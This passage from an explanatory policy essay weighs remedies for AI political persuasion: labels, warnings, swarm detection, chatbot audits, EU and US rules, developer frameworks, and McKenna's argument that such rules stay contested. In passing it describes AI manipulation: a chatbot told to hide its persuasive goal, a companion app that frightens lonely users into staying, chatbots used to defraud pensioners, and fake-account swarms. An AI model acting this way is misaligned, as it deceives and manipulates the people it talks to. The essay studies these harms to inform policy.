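A remedy for one danger can make another worse. For example, the region might set up an office to check every political chatbot and block false claims. That should reduce misinformation, but it would also let one office decide what two million voters can hear about trams. The government appoints the office's staff and may itself want the trams built.

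Even an honest office would make mistakes, and its mistakes would affect everybody. Suppose it judges 95% of disputed claims correctly. If 11 newspapers judged the same claims independently, and each was right only 80% of the time, the majority would be right about 99% of the time. Real newspapers copy one another and share assumptions, so their advantage would be smaller. But an office with no competitors would still need to be extremely reliable to do better than a varied press.

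Restrictions on open-weight models involve a similar conflict. They would make it harder to run a swarm of fake accounts beyond any company's control, but they would leave honest campaigns dependent on a few developers. Releasing more models would have the opposite effects, and a developer can't recall a model once it is released, even if the swarms turn out to be the bigger problem.

### Labels and warnings

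The simplest remedy is to tell people that AI wrote what they are reading. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some people that an expert AI model wrote the message, told others that a human policy expert wrote it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

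The messages raised support by 9.7 points on average. The AI label made no detectable difference, even though 94.6% of the people who saw it believed it. They also rated the message about as accurate as other people did and were about as willing to share it. The label called the AI an expert, which may have offset some distrust, so a plainer label could reduce the messages' effect slightly.

In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) tested a plainer label in conversations with a chatbot that promoted a policy on behalf of a campaign. They ran the experiment with 1,500 UK participants in late July 2026, just before the European Union's AI Act began requiring chatbot providers to tell users they are talking to an AI. One group saw a prominent "AI-generated" label. Another saw the label and the chatbot's actual instructions, including which side it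 would argue for and how.

In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) tested a general warning on 3,208 Americans in two experiments. The warning explained that people can instruct chatbots to persuade, and that chatbots may emphasise one side of an issue.

| Experiment | What people were told | Effect on persuasion |
|---|---|---|
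| Gallegos and colleagues | An expert AI wrote this message | 0.1 points more than with no label (could be chance) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | You are talking to an AI | 13.1 points, against 12.6 with no label (could be chance) |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | You are talking to an AI, and these are its instructions | 6.3 points, against 12.6 with no label |
| Orchinik and Rand | Chatbots can be told to persuade and may be one-sided | 48% less than with no warning |

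The plain label probably failed because it told people nothing new. At least 98% of participants in each of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's groups, including the one that saw no label, knew they were talking to an AI. Labels may be more informative on social media, where people often can't tell whether AI made an image. But *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which labelling AI images made people less likely to believe the accompanying claims, whether true or false. It also made them more willing to believe false claims illustrated with human-made images.

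Revealing the instructions halved the persuasive effect, and the estimates were in the same direction on all 60 policy issues. But those instructions included an order to hide the chatbot's persuasive goal, which people may have been partly reacting to. An honest campaign might lose less by publishing its instructions. If the tram company's persuasive effect halved, the company would still gain 50,000 supporters, at about $147 each instead of $74.

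Few campaigns would voluntarily disclose their instructions. People who saw the instructions also found the campaign's methods less acceptable and wanted tougher penalties for the campaign. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore argue that disclosure should be compulsory, and that it should be open to auditing because a campaign could otherwise publish a misleading version.

Orchinik and Rand's result bears on whether a chatbot's 37 true claims amount to manipulation. If everyone already allowed for one-sided evidence, a warning about it should have made little difference. The large drop suggests that many people don't think about it unless reminded. The result doesn't show whether people who saw the warning gave the evidence the right weight or dismissed good arguments too.

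The 48% figure may understate how much the warning helped. Extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle when people answer the same question twice, and because the chatbot argued against people's initial views, this drift can look like persuasion. For example, if opinions moved by 8 points without the warning and 4 with it, but 2 points in each case were drift, then the warning cut persuasion from 6 points to 2, a reduction of two-thirds, not half.

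Orchinik and Rand also told some people which way the chatbot would argue, but this had no detectable effect beyond that of the general warning. A platform could therefore show everyone the same warning without finding out which way each chatbot will argue. The warning did not detectably reduce trust in AI in general. However, people read it just before the conversation, and nobody knows whether it would still work after they had seen it many times.

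Longer training can also help. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) describes a 15-minute exercise in which people act out how developers train a language model. The exercise made them less susceptible to AI persuasion, though their improved knowledge of AI didn't seem to be the reason. Giving it to two million voters would take 500,000 hours, so it is better suited to schools than to a referendum campaign.

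Warnings had much less effect in some of the experiments described earlier, including those on "Sponsored" books and biased writing assistants. This may be because a short tag doesn't explain how the seller might mislead the buyer, whereas Orchinik and Rand's warning explained that a chatbot may select its evidence. The subjects and methods also differed, so this is only a guess.

Whether less persuasion is an improvement depends on which account one accepts. If the danger is manipulation, it is good for people to decide knowing more about what the chatbot is doing, even if fewer end up supporting the trams. If the danger is false belief, a warning does harm whenever it makes someone reject a true claim. Orchinik and Rand call for work on warnings that make people more discerning rather than just more sceptical.

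### Detection, audits and wider access

Warnings can't help people who don't know they are talking to a chatbot, or who see a fake crowd on a forum. Platforms have to find the accounts behind the crowd, and a detector that sounds accurate can still wrongly flag many real people. Suppose 10,000 of a platform's 10 million accounts belong to a swarm. A detector that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags one honest account in 200 would find 9,000 fake accounts and flag about 50,000 real people. Looking for groups of accounts that act together should reduce these errors, but a platform would still need to check the results before removing anyone.

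Software that recognises AI-written text is a poor substitute. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, used such software on campaign material from 12,977 American candidates between 2023 and 2025. They found that AI content had increased significantly and that campaigns often did not disclose it. But their text detector needed at least 70 tokens, or roughly 50 words, so it couldn't assess many short posts. It also can't distinguish a leaflet that a volunteer tidied up with AI from posts by an operator running a thousand fake residents.

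Independent audits are more useful when the worry is that a developer or operator controls what a chatbot says. An auditor asks the same questions repeatedly and looks for patterns in the answers. Suppose 20% of an ordinary chatbot's answers about a tram line leave out its stop outside the hospital, compared with 40% of a steered version's answers. Comparing about 80 answers from each would give the auditor an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and collecting them would cost very little.

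It is harder to know what a complete answer contains and what to compare the answers with. Last month's answers are a good comparison if the operator has only just started steering the answers, but not if it has steered them from the beginning. Auditors also need to use real people's accounts, as the Princeton project did with ChatGPT, because a chatbot with a memory may answer its regular users differently.

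Audits should concentrate on questions that users ask about politics, since hidden mentions in other conversations had little effect in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Audits would not help much with the tram company's chatbot, which is openly one-sided. An audit could confirm that the chatbot's claims were true and that it made the same case to everyone, but not that the bus company had a fair chance to reply.

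Wider access to persuasive tools might help with that. The Argument's opinion piece *Who is arguing for?* makes the hopeful case that if AI can make anyone sound cogent, people who are open to persuasion will have to judge the arguments themselves. Some evidence suggests that outsiders are keener to use the technology. Gueorguieva and colleagues found significantly less AI content in incumbents' campaigns than in their challengers'.

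But better tools do little to help challengers and small groups whose main problem is a lack of listeners, as in the earlier example of the tram company and the residents. Wider access also gives the same tools to fraudsters and swarm operators.

### The accounts behind current rules

American state laws mostly treat misinformation as the danger. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states passed laws that ban deceptive AI content in elections or require a label on it. Most apply only in the last 30 to 120 days before a vote. Gueorguieva and colleagues found no measurable overall reduction in AI content among candidates in those states, but they did find a modest one in federal races. This is a weak test of the laws, because the researchers counted all detectable AI content, while the laws mainly cover content that is "materially deceptive".

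The European Union's AI Act contains a ban that comes closest to the manipulation account. According to the Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator, several conditions must all hold before the ban applies:

1. Somebody sells, deploys or uses an AI system.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially.
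4. This causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The EU AI Act's preamble, in the European Commission's *Recital 29*, covers both hidden manipulation and techniques that people are aware of but can't control or resist. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that nobody has to intend the manipulation. A companion app that learned to frighten lonely users into staying could therefore break the law even if its maker had only aimed for longer conversations, provided the harm was serious enough.

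The tram company's chatbot would almost certainly be legal under this ban. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) notes an exception for "lawful persuasion", which is transparent and respects people's autonomy. If the sponsor were hidden, the chatbot would no longer be transparent, but a regulator would still have to show significant harm, and it is unclear whether a vote for trams counts as harm. The ban applies much more clearly to the fraudster who uses a companion chatbot to take pensioners' savings than to a political campaign.

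Responsibility falls on both the company that provides an AI system and the organisation that uses it. In the *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the Commission expects chatbot providers to build in safeguards and users not to bypass them. The Act's exemption for open-source systems doesn't cover banned practices, so a campaign that downloads an open-source model is still subject to the ban. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and the Commission wants regulators to interpret the ban narrowly partly because the penalties are severe.

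Other European rules address different dangers. One requires disclosure that a chatbot is an AI, which most users already know. The EU's regulation on political advertising addresses secrecy and personalisation by requiring advertisers to name their sponsors and explain how they used personal data for targeting. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr suggest this regulation as a better model for chatbot rules, though it doesn't cover chatbots now.

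The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), written for developers of general-purpose models, combines several accounts. It defines harmful manipulation as the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs" by targeting large populations or important decision-makers. The methods it names are persuasion, deception and personalised targeting. It also lists false content and concentration of power among the risks developers should consider. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, developers who follow the code must always assess harmful manipulation and three other risks, including large cyberattacks.

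The experts who led the drafting describe the code as voluntary, and the chapter on these risks covers only the most advanced models. Limiting the chapter to those models makes sense for cyberattacks, where the strongest models can do things that others can't, but less sense for persuasion, because a small model with the right post-training can be about as persuasive as a much larger one. The tram company could use a model too weak for the chapter to cover and lose little persuasive power.

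Google DeepMind treats manipulation as a severe risk in its own right. In September 2025 it added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous abilities it tests for. The threshold follows the manipulation account and covers only models that someone could misuse to substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. But testing a model can't show how many people it will reach, so a weaker model in a popular assistant might do more harm than a stronger one with few users.

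OpenAI moved in the other direction. The first version of its Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked persuasion alongside risks such as biological weapons. In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the list and said it would deal with it in other ways, including restricting the use of its products for political campaigning and investigating influence operations. That approach focuses on who is using a model and for what. It would stop the tram company from using OpenAI's models even if its chatbot was honest, but the company could switch to an open-weight model the same day.

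### The Political Argument

In what McKenna calls the Political Argument, agreeing on when AI persuasion is acceptable would settle very little. Even if everyone accepted that the claims must be true, that people must hear a balance of arguments and that the persuader must mean well, they would still disagree about whether a particular chatbot met those conditions. Rules meant to resolve political conflicts would give people something new to fight over.

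McKenna's example is a new vaccine that has passed all the usual checks. Health officials need about 95% of people to take it, so they build a chatbot to reassure hesitant parents. People who trust the vaccine see a truthful chatbot doing good. People who think the vaccine does more harm than good see the government using a machine to mislead parents, and may campaign against it. The more often this happens, the more suspicious people will become of the technology itself.

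There are already signs of this. The Trump administration has campaigned against "woke AI", and prominent Democrats have objected that AI reproduces racial and other biases. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, telling people that ChatGPT was biased against their party made it 28% less persuasive when it tried to correct their misconceptions about economics, even though it was instructed to stay truthful. The share who completely abandoned their misconception fell from 34% to 22%.

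People who read the strongest version of that message wrote more and argued back more, so they hadn't simply stopped listening. The experiment suggests that a politician can make a truthful chatbot less persuasive just by calling it biased, which is a problem for any remedy that relies on chatbots to correct false beliefs.

One reply to McKenna is to choose rules that don't require anyone to decide what is true. Supporters and opponents of the vaccine can agree that the health ministry is paying for the chatbot and has instructed it to raise vaccination rates. The ministry could publish those instructions word for word and let parents decide what to make of them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results suggest that such a disclosure would substantially change how people respond.

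This narrows the disagreement but doesn't end it. The ministry may say that its chatbot only informs parents and so has no persuasive intent to disclose. A rule that covers every chatbot with a system prompt would avoid that dispute, but it would also cover thousands of shops and banks, and parents might stop reading the disclosures.

Another reply is that disputed rules can still be useful. People often disagree about whether a newspaper has libelled somebody, yet libel law discourages some of the worst lies. McKenna's argument shows that rules on AI persuasion won't produce political agreement, but that is a lot to expect of any rule. The rules could still stop a campaign from hiding its sponsor or giving a false deadline for voter registration, which most people on both sides would recognise as wrong.

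It also helps to write the rules before anyone knows who they will favour, and to apply them to everybody. The tram and bus companies would both have to publish their instructions. But the same rule can affect some sources more than others. A warning might halve the effect of the ministry's chatbot but do nothing to the rumour about side effects that parents pass on at the school gate. The ministry might reasonably ask for an exemption, but that would give its opponents a new reason to distrust it.
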